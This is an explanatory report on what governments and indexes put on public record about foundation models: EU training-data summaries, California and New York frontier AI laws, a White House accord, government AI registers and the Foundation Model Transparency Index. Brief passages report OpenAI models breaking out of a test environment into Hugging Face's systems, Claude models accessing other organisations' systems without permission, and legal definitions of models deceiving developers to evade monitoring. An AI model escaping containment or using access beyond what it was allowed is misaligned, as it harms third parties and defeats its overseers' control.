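The summary of training content follows a template that the AI Office issued in July 2025. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes it as a six-page form with three sections. The first identifies the developer and the model and gives the types and rough amounts of data. The second lists the data sources: public datasets, private datasets, content crawled from websites, data from users, synthetic data generated by other AI models, and any other sources. The third covers copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content.

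The form is meant to help people enforce copyright and data protection rights, but it also records basic facts about deployment. It has fields for the model's versioned name, the earlier model it derives from, if any, and the date the developer placed it on the EU market. A complete set of summaries would therefore come closer to a public catalogue of foundation models than anything else in EU law. China's public lists have no fields for versions or base models.

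Maynard notes in *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency* that there is no single official registry of completed training-data summaries, because each developer publishes its own. Outsiders have had to collect them. The most thorough count comes from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work.

The number of published summaries has grown quickly from almost nothing. In December 2025, four months after the duty began, Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released major new models in the EU without any meaningful summary. Blankvoort and colleagues found five summaries by 12 January 2026. In early August, just after the Commission gained the power to impose fines, the AI Accountability Lab had assessed 39 summaries and found 20 still missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries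 assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). By 2 December, the lab's regularly updated tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and another 46 models for which the lab could not find one.

Both totals need qualification. Microsoft published 20 of the 80 summaries, several of them for small research models from 2023. Those were not due until August 2027, the deadline for models that were on the market before August 2025. The lab calls its analysis of the 46 models without a summary preliminary, and closely related models can share one. For example, OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, which may be allowed if Sol is a variant of Luna without significant differences. Google accounts for 14 of the 46 and Anthropic for six, including Claude Opus 4.6.

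Chinese developers have begun to comply. In August the lab found a summary from only one, MiniMax. The December tracker adds Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek. It does not list Alibaba or Moonshot, whose Kimi model GitHub offers in Copilot, as having published a summary or as missing one.

Blankvoort and colleagues devised 242 questions for judging the summaries, and the lab uses them to award two grades. The transparency grade measures whether a summary is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and the usefulness grade measures whether people can find, understand and act on it.

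| Developer and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | A | A+ |
| Hugging Face, SmolLM3-3B | B+ | B+ |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | C | D+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Microsoft, Phi-4 | D | F |

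Small developers, mostly European ones with open models, received the best grades, which shows that the form can be completed well. They probably had less to hide from competitors and copyright lawyers. Signing the Code of Practice seems to make little difference to the grades. Meta refused to sign it and received the same grades as Anthropic did for most of its models.

The grades involve judgement, and the lab openly campaigns for fuller disclosure. Its specific complaints are easier to check. The template requires developers to list the websites from which they took the most data, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. For large companies, this means the top 10 percent of domains by volume. In August the lab found that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled. Most said they used Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, but not which of its dated versions. Without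 knowing the version, a newspaper can't work out whether its articles were in the training data. Some developers, including Mistral, left out the names of their crawlers, which website owners need to block them.

Other answers committed the company to very little. Microsoft wrote that it "may" take certain measures to filter illegal content, so a reader can't tell whether it did so for this model. Google used a single document for a whole family of models despite significant differences in how it trained them. The lab also had trouble finding the summaries. OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act, not with its model documentation.

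Some of the vagueness comes from the template. Developers report the amount of text in one of three bands, and the middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model could have ten thousand times as much text as another in the same band. In *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, Maynard found that xAI put Grok 4.5 in the largest band for text, images, audio and video, and reported using all six categories of source. He considers the questions about sources more informative than the bands, which often group very different models together.

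### Enforcement since August 2026

Until 2 August 2026, the AI Office could not punish a developer that ignored these duties. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can now request information and documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures, and fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

So far it has mostly requested information, sending its first formal requests on 24 August. Around the same time it opened a complaint tool, a channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on someone else's model. It is also investigating the training summaries, according to a press report that the AI Accountability Lab cites.

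The AI Act has a private channel for reporting serious incidents, but the regulator apparently learned of one this summer in the same way as the public. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, one of the lawmakers who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company's blog post.

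*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that by November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. The Act treats information that developers supply in this way as confidential, so the public may never see the answers.

In the same month, several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders. They asked the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations of models and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves, including how much computing power they used. A developer that understated that figure could keep its model below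 the threshold, and the Commission would receive no notification to act on.

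## What do the United States and other countries put on public record?

The US federal government has no registry of foundation models and relies mostly on voluntary agreements, which put very little on public record. California has required large developers to publish safety documents since January 2026. New York will do the same from January 2027 and will also keep a public list of those developers. Several governments publish more about the AI they use themselves, but the entries often leave out the underlying model.

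### The federal reporting duty that Trump revoked

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 would have required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a threshold that no existing model had reached, and on computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. Convergence Analysis (2024), a research group, counted the order as a preliminary version of a model registry, which was then a new idea in American policy.

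Developers would have had to report three things on a continuing basis:

- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected the training from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they kept the weights secure
- how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave

Officials would have learned of a powerful model while the developer was still training it, but the reports were confidential, and the order gave the public no right to read them. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025 (CGTN, 2026).

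In June 2026 Trump signed an order that brought back government review of new models on a voluntary basis. Under the order, officials use classified tests to measure a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. According to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

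The rules of the review are also secret. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported in August that only a select group of companies would know the details. In September a coalition of advocates asked Trump to release the framework, in a letter published by ARI (2026). The EU's list of systemic-risk models is missing, but the law at least requires the Commission to publish it. Under the American order, outsiders cannot see the test that would put a model on such a list.

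### Who the state laws cover

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect a year later. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced much of the bill's text with language from California's act.

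Both laws now cover foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. New York's original bill covered a model only if the computing for its training also cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The final version drops that requirement. Instead, both states place heavier duties on "large frontier developers", which have more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue.

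The calculation includes any later fine-tuning as well as the original training. However, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended text, defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power to train the model. A company that lightly adapts someone else's open-weight model would therefore probably not qualify.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
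|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Every frontier developer publishes | A transparency report for each new or substantially modified model | The same |
| Large developers also publish | A safety framework, and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk | The same |
| Every frontier developer reports privately | Critical safety incidents | The same |
| Large developers also report privately | Summaries of risks from their own internal use of models, normally every three months | The same |
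| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury |
| Public list of large developers | No | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

### What developers must publish

The developer must publish the transparency report by the time it deploys the model. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, supported languages, kinds of output, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved. DWT's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts this public duty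 with the EU's approach, under which similar information goes directly to regulators.

Most of the basic items are already easy to find on a product page. Developers can also meet the duty by including the items in a larger document, such as the system cards that many publish with new models. The laws probably matter more for a developer that would otherwise publish nothing. New York's legislature gives this reason in the amended law, saying that major companies already commonly published safety frameworks but that not all developers gave consistent and sufficient information.

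The report has no fields for the model's size, the hosts that run it, the distribution channels or the number of users. It also omits the amount of computing used in training, which determines whether the law applies. If a developer publishes no report, an outsider can't easily tell whether its model falls below the computing threshold or the developer has broken the law.

The safety framework describes how a large developer handles catastrophic risk in general. It must explain, for example, how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does in response, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages risks from models its own staff use. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

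The developer also has to explain in the framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. Because the developer sets these criteria, it has some control over how many versions appear on the record. It could treat each update in a series as minor even if the final model behaved very differently from the one in the original report. Still, outsiders will be able to read the criteria and compare them with the company's release notes, which they can't do with China's registry.

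Developers may remove trade secrets from any of these documents, along with details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. New York requires them to describe, as far as they safely can, what kind of information they removed and why, so readers will usually know that something is missing. Developers must also keep the full version for five years.

The legal definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. It covers a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. A model that unfairly rejected thousands of job applicants would fall outside the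 definition, so these laws would not put that harm on record.

### What the states will keep to themselves

Reports of critical safety incidents go to California's Office of Emergency Services and, in New York, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The New York report is short and gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. Members of the public can report incidents too, but the office only has to review the reports that developers submit.

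Few incidents are likely to qualify. New York's definition has four categories, and three require actual harm: death or injury from the theft of model weights or tampering with them, death or injury from loss of control, and harm on the catastrophic scale described above. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during tests designed to provoke it does not count.

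In July 2026, for example, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems from a test environment. If a similar break-in happened in New York next year and nobody was hurt, the developer would have to report it only if it fitted the fourth category, and a lawyer could plausibly argue either way. OpenAI announced the July incident itself, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models accessed other organisations' systems without permission. Voluntary announcements may therefore remain a better public source on such events than the new legal channel.

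New York exempts the incident reports and the summaries of internal-use risks from its freedom of information law. From January 2028, the office will send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report with anonymised totals. California's first annual report is due a year earlier. If only two or three incidents occur in a year, officials may have to say very little about each one to keep the companies anonymous.

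### New York's list of developers

New York's disclosure statement is the closest thing to a registry in either law. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model gets a new owner. The developers share the office's running costs.

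| Part of the statement | What the developer gives |
|---|---|
| Identity | Its name and every name under which it does business |
| Places of business | Its main address and each office in New York State |
| Ownership, if the company or its ultimate parent is private | Everyone who owns 5 percent or more, and everyone who did in the past five years |
| Ownership, if the company or its ultimate parent is publicly traded | Everyone who owns 50 percent or more |
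| Contacts | Three people who can answer questions from officials |

The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. That exclusion suggests that the office could publish the rest of the statement, including the owners, but the law doesn't clearly require it to publish more than the developers' names.

The ownership rule could reveal a good deal about private companies, whose large investors include businesses that also host or sell their models. It reveals much less about companies whose shares trade publicly. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic has issued a prospectus for a stock market listing. Once listed, Anthropic would have to name an owner only if that owner held at least half the company, and it may not have one.

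New York's list will name developers rather than models. A New Yorker will be able to check whether a company has filed, but will have to go to the company's website to learn what it has released. The EU's planned list, by contrast, would name models and possibly nothing else. The New York office can add reporting or publication requirements by regulation, so it could later ask for a list of models without a new law.

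The penalties are small for companies of this size. Failing to file the statement, or to correct false information in it, costs $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. That is less than 0.1% of the minimum revenue that makes a developer "large". Larger penalties of up to $1 million or $3 million apply when a large developer fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, or does not follow its own framework. Only the attorney general can seek them, and the law gives private citizens no right to sue over violations.

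Smaller frontier developers have to publish the basic transparency report and report incidents, but the law's section on civil penalties mentions only large developers. A start-up with a very powerful model and $400 million in revenue would therefore have these duties but face no obvious fine for ignoring them.

### California's law on training data

California has a separate law on training data, AB 2013, which covers far more companies and has no computing or revenue threshold. According to the summary of existing law in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), it applies to generative AI systems and services released since 1 January 2022 and available to Californians. Their developers had to post documentation about the training data on their websites by 1 January 2026, and must do so before each later release or substantial modification.

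AB 2013 lists twelve items for a "high-level summary" of the training data. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number and types of data points, the dates of collection, and whether the data contain copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic data. Developers must also say whether they bought or licensed any of the data. A company that substantially modifies a model also counts as a developer, so the law can apply to businesses that SB 53 does not cover. The law exempts some systems, such as those made only for security or for national defence.

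California's law doesn't prescribe a standard form, a minimum length or a central place to publish. A developer's summary could probably describe its sources only as "publicly available web pages", whereas the EU's template at least makes developers answer the same questions in the same order. The California law also sets no penalty of its own, so the state would have to rely on more general consumer protection law to enforce it.

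### Whether federal action has displaced the state laws

The Trump administration has tried to remove state AI laws but has not yet succeeded against these three. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, President Trump directed federal agencies to challenge state laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration would need a court ruling or an act of Congress to remove one.

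The White House has since proposed that Congress override state AI laws. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, listed the proposal as not enacted in July (*White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and Duball reports that Congress was still deadlocked at the end of September. California's laws therefore appear to remain in force, and New York's is due to begin on schedule.

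Under New York's RAISE Act, if the federal government adopted incident reporting rules at least as strict as the state's, the state office could let developers follow the federal rules instead. Developers would still have to send New York a copy of each report when they sent it to the federal authorities.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The White House now lists xAI under its parent company, SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although they host many of the models that the signing companies develop.

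Under the two-page accord, companies should monitor the abilities and alignment of their models in training and deployment, have an internal team check that these controls work, hire an independent auditor or evaluator to assess them, and set up a board committee to oversee the results. The accord has no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding".

It originally had no dates either. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that the companies agreed with the administration's AI task force on 3 December.

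| By | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and announce its roadmap for technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt basic in-house standards for those controls, and try to have independent directors meet to check that it is keeping to the accord |

The companies have promised to announce only the roadmap. The auditors will report to the board committee, and neither the accord nor the new timetable commits a company to publishing the findings. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, and the public might learn at most the auditor's name. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who may do the work or what independence means. She runs a firm that sells such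 assessments, but the omission is clear from the accord's text.

Stan (2026) wrote in October, in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, that the task force had also told companies to report incidents in which their models misbehave. These reports could give officials a much fuller picture than the state laws will, but they would not by themselves create a public record.

### Registers of the AI that governments use

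Governments have been more willing to publish information about their own AI than to require developers to do the same. Government registers list uses of AI, such as a chatbot for taxpayers or software that sorts visa applications. Many of these tools are much simpler than a foundation model, but an entry can show where a foundation model is used if it names the model.

| Register | Main fields | Size | Is the foundation model named? |
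|---|---|---|---|
| US federal AI use case inventory | Agency, purpose, outputs, stage of development, whether the agency built or bought the tool, use of personal data; for riskier uses, testing and appeals | More than 1,700 uses in December 2024 | Sometimes, in the description |
| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Owner, supplier, purpose, role in decisions, human review, appeals, model name and version, data, risks | 33 records in January 2025 | Yes, if the department completes the field |
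| Dutch Algorithm Register | Organisation, purpose, impact, legal basis, human intervention, risk management, data, technical operation, supplier | More than 1,000 descriptions by late 2025 | Sometimes, in the technical description |
| Canada's federal AI Register | Institution, purpose, users, capabilities, whether a vendor or the government built it, use of personal data | More than 400 systems from 42 institutions in November 2025 | Sometimes, in the description |

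The American inventory of AI uses began with an executive order in 2020, and Congress later wrote it into law. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to contribute. In 2025, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the inventories of 11 agencies. It found that their listed uses grew from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and that generative AI uses grew from 32 to 282.

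The inventory is less good at identifying the models. In January 2026, Wired described an entry from Immigration and Customs Enforcement for a tool that summarises and translates tips from the public. The entry lists Palantir as the supplier and states that the tool uses commercially available large language models, but doesn't name them. If researchers found that a particular model mistranslated Spanish, for example, a reader couldn't tell from the inventory whether these tips were affected.

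The British standard is the most detailed of the four. A record has a short description for the general public, followed by a longer section for specialists. It covers how officials worked before they had the tool, the alternatives they considered, how much the tool influences a decision and how someone can appeal. The form has separate fields for the name and version of each model, so a complete record would let a citizen trace a government chatbot to the exact release behind it.

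But departments have been slow to complete the records. The British government announced in February 2024 that the standard would become compulsory for central departments. In November, the Guardian reported that none had registered a tool since. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted 33 records by January 2025 and criticised the slow progress. In an earlier survey by the National Audit Office, 37 percent of 87 government bodies said they had already deployed AI, typically for one or two uses each. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the standard doesn't cover every internal tool, but the gap is still large for a compulsory record.

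In 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations which AI systems they were using, were testing or had stopped using. They reported 433 systems, of which only 5 percent were in the Algorithm Register. Some omissions were to be expected, because registration was not yet a legal duty and some of the systems were experiments, but the register was still a poor guide to the government's use of AI.

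Entries can also be wrong. In 2023 the GAO examined the inventories of 20 American agencies and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15. Some inventories listed tools that the agencies later decided were not AI. Counting entries may therefore overstate the number of AI tools at some agencies and understate it at others.

Canada's Treasury Board, which oversees federal administration, published the newest register in November 2025 as an early version and planned to revise it after consultation. The register brings together information that departments had scattered across impact assessments, privacy summaries and other documents. It would take an outside audit like the Dutch one to show how many systems the 42 institutions left out.

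### Company reports under the Hiroshima Process

In 2023, the G7 countries adopted a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, known as the Hiroshima Process. The OECD opened a public reporting system for it in February 2025. Organisations fill in a common questionnaire, and the OECD publishes their answers on one website.

The questionnaire has seven parts:

- how the organisation identifies and evaluates risks
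- how it manages those risks and protects its systems and data
- what it publishes about its advanced AI systems
- how it organises internal oversight and responds to incidents
- how it helps people recognise AI-generated content
- what research on safety it carries out or funds
- how its work serves wider human interests, such as health or education

The first 20 reports appeared in April 2025. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took part, along with several large Japanese companies, including Fujitsu, NEC and SoftBank. Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. Any organisation that develops advanced AI can volunteer, and some participants are small firms that few people would think of as foundation model developers.

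Each report describes an organisation rather than a specific model. A reader can compare Google's and Microsoft's answers on whether they have a process for outside testing, but will probably need the model card to find out whether outsiders tested a specific version of Gemini. The OECD does not verify the answers. They are mostly free text, so one company may describe a particular test while another says that it takes testing seriously.

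## How does the Foundation Model Transparency Index score developers?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores each developer on the same 100 yes-or-no questions about its main model, with one point for every adequate answer. As of early December 2026, the latest edition was from December 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies, which averaged 40.69 points. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, and xAI both scored 14.

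The index measures how much developers disclose, not how safe their models are. IBM, for example, published its model's test scores in seven categories of harmful output, which ranged from 0.81 to 0.87 on a scale where higher is better. It earned a point for publishing the scores and would have earned the same point if they had been much worse.

### Three editions

Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models published the first edition of the index in October 2023 with colleagues at Princeton and MIT. Rishi Bommasani, who leads the index, said developers were becoming less transparent, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023). The researchers collected information that 10 companies had already made public, scored it, and let the companies dispute the results. The average score was 37 and the highest was 54.

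For its second edition, in May 2024, the Foundation Model Transparency Index asked companies to submit reports addressing every indicator, and 14 did. Companies could now disclose information that outsiders would not have found, and they released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. The average score rose to 58.

The 2025 edition has 55 new indicators, 36 adapted from old ones and nine unchanged. The average score fell by 17 points, but this doesn't by itself show that developers became more secretive, because the indicators and the companies assessed both changed.

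### What the indicators ask

| Group | Indicators | Subjects | Average points | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 34 | Training data, computing power, energy, methods, cost | 9.2 | 0 and 34 |
| Model | 30 | Size and design, access, capabilities, risks, safeguards, release | 13.8 | 5 and 28 |
| Use | 36 | Usage, impact, monitoring, rules for users, accountability | 17.8 | 7 and 33 |

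Each indicator consists of a question, notes on what earns the point and, since 2025, a sample answer. Some questions also became stricter that year. Developers used to get a point for clearly describing several things a model could do, even in general terms, but now they must list the capabilities they deliberately trained into it after the main training run. The researchers also count a test as reproducible only if the company publishes the code and prompts.

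The researchers made other questions easier because companies had disclosed nothing on several topics. They now ask only for the five largest sources of each kind of data, and they are lenient about how a company ranks them.

### One indicator from question to point

Indicator 7 measures whether a developer has disclosed "details related to compensation" for each of its five largest sources of licensed data, which it uses under contracts with the owners. The developer can either describe the payment structure in the contract or state that the contract forbids this.

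IBM's answer, in Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, covers four data suppliers. IBM pays a licence fee to OntoChem IT Solutions, Scale and the engineers' association IEEE, but does not disclose the amounts. It says it cannot discuss its payments to the fourth, Webhose, because their contract prohibits disclosure. The scorers awarded the point because IBM had clearly stated the prohibition.

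Google did worse on the preceding indicator, for naming the suppliers of licensed data. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* gives Google's response as "We do not publicly disclose this information about our training data", which earned no point. A developer therefore gets no point for refusing to name its suppliers, but can get one for refusing to discuss payment if a contract requires it. This exception is reasonable up to a point, since the company may have no choice once it has signed. But it chose to sign, and it could agree to the same clause with every supplier.

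A related rule gives a company a point for naming who holds information it lacks. A developer that trains its model on rented computers may not know how much electricity they used. Since 2025, it earns the energy point if it says so and names the cloud company it would need to get the figure from. Outsiders then know whom to ask, but the developer hasn't published the figure. The rule probably helped IBM, which earned four of the five points on usage data, and Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, which earned all five. Both said that they lacked key information from the companies that deploy their models.

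Developers can also earn points by stating that they don't do something. IBM says it trained its model without customers' prompts and without commissioning new data from human workers. Those two statements earned it five points, because separate indicators cover the sources of each kind of data, the notice given to users, the instructions given to workers, and workers' pay and conditions.

### Who wrote the reports

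The researchers contacted 23 companies in April 2025. Seven agreed to write their own reports, down from 14 the year before. They had four weeks, or up to six if they asked for more time. The researchers wrote reports for six other companies they considered too important to leave out. For these, they searched company websites, code repositories, technical papers and filings with regulators, and accepted only information from the companies themselves.

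The researchers also built a search agent on Anthropic's Claude 4 to look for the same information. On average, the agent found information the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information they had found on eight. It was good at finding policies scattered across many web pages but weaker on long technical documents. Some of its results were irrelevant, so the researchers reviewed them all. They also decided every score themselves.

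The other ten companies do not appear in the index. Wan and colleagues name nine of them. Zhipu AI and Stability AI did not reply, while 01.AI, Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia declined. One company said it didn't see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. A third thought this kind of transparency was inappropriate for companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers all sell to businesses. Absent companies are left unscored rather than given a zero, so Microsoft and Apple avoided the kind of low ranking given to xAI and Mistral, which also submitted nothing.

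### How the researchers scored them

Two team members independently scored each of the 13 companies on all 100 indicators, producing 1,300 pairs of scores. They agreed on 89.4 percent of the pairs and settled the other 138 by discussion. If they had awarded points at random at the same overall rate, they would have agreed a little over half the time, so they evidently read the rules in much the same way.

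Each company then received its draft scores and had a week to make an initial response. Many followed up with long email exchanges and meetings. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their answers on 18.9 indicators, and scores rose by 9.71 points. The average rise probably covers seven of the 13 companies, because 13 whole-number changes cannot average 9.71. AI21 Labs gained the most, with 19 points. Nearly all the changes followed from what the companies told the researchers, though a few came from the researchers making their scoring more consistent.

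The effort a company puts into reporting has a large effect on its score. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, while the other six averaged 25. On 59 percent of the indicators about inputs, only companies that had written their own reports earned a point. Many of these indicators require information that a company is unlikely to have published already, such as an organisation chart of the teams behind the model.

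The companies that wrote reports may also be more open in general. Wan and colleagues checked this with six indicators that depend on something already public, such as downloadable weights or a log of changes to the model. Companies that had written reports averaged 4.6 out of six on these indicators, and the others averaged 3.5. This difference is much smaller than the gap in total scores.

### The scores

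| Developer | Model | Score | Report first written by | Weights | Sells to | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 95 | Company | Open | Businesses | Signed |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | 72 | Company | Closed | Businesses | Signed |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | 66 | Company | Open | Businesses | Not signed |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 46 | Researchers | Closed | Both | Signed |
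| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 41 | Company | Closed | Both | Signed |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | 39 | Company | Closed | Businesses | Signed |
| OpenAI | o3 | 35 | Company | Closed | Both | Signed |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 32 | Researchers | Open | Both | Not signed |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 31 | Company | Open | Consumers | Not signed |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 26 | Researchers | Open | Both | Not signed |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | 18 | Researchers | Closed | Both | Signed |
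| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | 14 | Researchers | Closed | Consumers | Not signed |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 14 | Researchers | Closed | Both | Signed in part |

One passage in the paper lists scores of 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta, but the published average is consistent with the 46 and 31 shown here. Each score applies only to the company's flagship model as of May 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI have since released newer models, so the table describes how these companies behaved in 2025 and may not reflect their current products.

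IBM scored 95, but according to Wan and colleagues, almost all its answers follow the format of the example answers that the researchers supplied. Stanford's research center also has partnerships with IBM and Google, which the researchers disclose and say did not affect the results. IBM did release a lot of information, including on six indicators that no other company disclosed.

### What companies disclose about data and computing

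| Disclosure | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Terms of use and a log of changes | 13 |
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Who supplied the computing power | 9 |
| The risks the developer considered | 9 |
| The safeguards it trained into the model | 8 |
| Protection of the weights against theft | 8 |
| How much risk the developer will accept before it restricts a release | 7 |
| Amount of training data | 5 |
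| Outside parties hired to assess risks | 5 |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| Tests of whether the safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
| Amount of computing used in training | 2 |
| Cost of building the model | 2 |
| Suppliers of licensed data | 1 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

Companies disclose the least about their training data. Five indicators cover its size, its languages, its subjects, whether any outsider can inspect it and whether anyone could reassemble it. Eight of the 13 companies scored zero on all five. On the 12 indicators about how developers acquired their data, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI scored zero and OpenAI scored one.

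To earn the index's point for languages, a developer must list every language that makes up at least 1 percent of its text and give each share to two significant figures. IBM estimated that 80 percent of its documents, excluding computer code, were in English, 2.3 percent in French and 2.1 percent in Spanish. It also reported using 12 trillion tokens and estimated that 40 percent of the data it acquired concerned finance and business. That last figure might help a bank or a hospital choose a model.

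Wan and colleagues expected the EU's compulsory training summaries to help, and they designed the new data indicators to match the EU template. But the law doesn't ensure answers as detailed as IBM's. In the summary for its Gemini models, Google (2026) describes its crawled data as "a broad range of publicly available online material".

Companies disclose almost as little about computing power. Nine named their supplier, but this was easy for the six established technology companies, which all used their own machines. Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much computing power they used for training.

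Disclosing training compute can be simple, as IBM's calculation shows. The company measured how many arithmetic operations one of its processors performed in an hour (6.8×10¹⁷) and multiplied this by the 832,102 processor-hours of one Granite 3.0 model's final training run, which gives 5.66×10²³ operations. The whole Granite 3.0 family, including experiments, took about nine times as many. The index nominally assessed Granite 3.3, not Granite 3.0.

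IBM's figure for training compute is less than a seventeenth of the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The companies that train the largest models disclose the least, and they are the ones that legal compute thresholds are meant to catch. Wan and colleagues make this comparison using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, since the companies' own figures are missing.

The gap remained a year later. In December 2026, *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) urged companies to publish how much computing they used to train each model. Ritchie noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently promised to be "extremely transparent", and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that the public deserved to know what was going on. Both companies have these figures and could publish them immediately.

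Ten of the 13 companies disclosed nothing on the main environmental indicators. Meta, one of the exceptions, estimated that training Llama 4 emitted 1,999 tons of greenhouse gases based on where the electricity came from, or zero after counting the renewable energy it bought to match its consumption. Some companies instead publish the environmental impact of an average request. This figure excludes training, and readers can't calculate a total without the number of requests.

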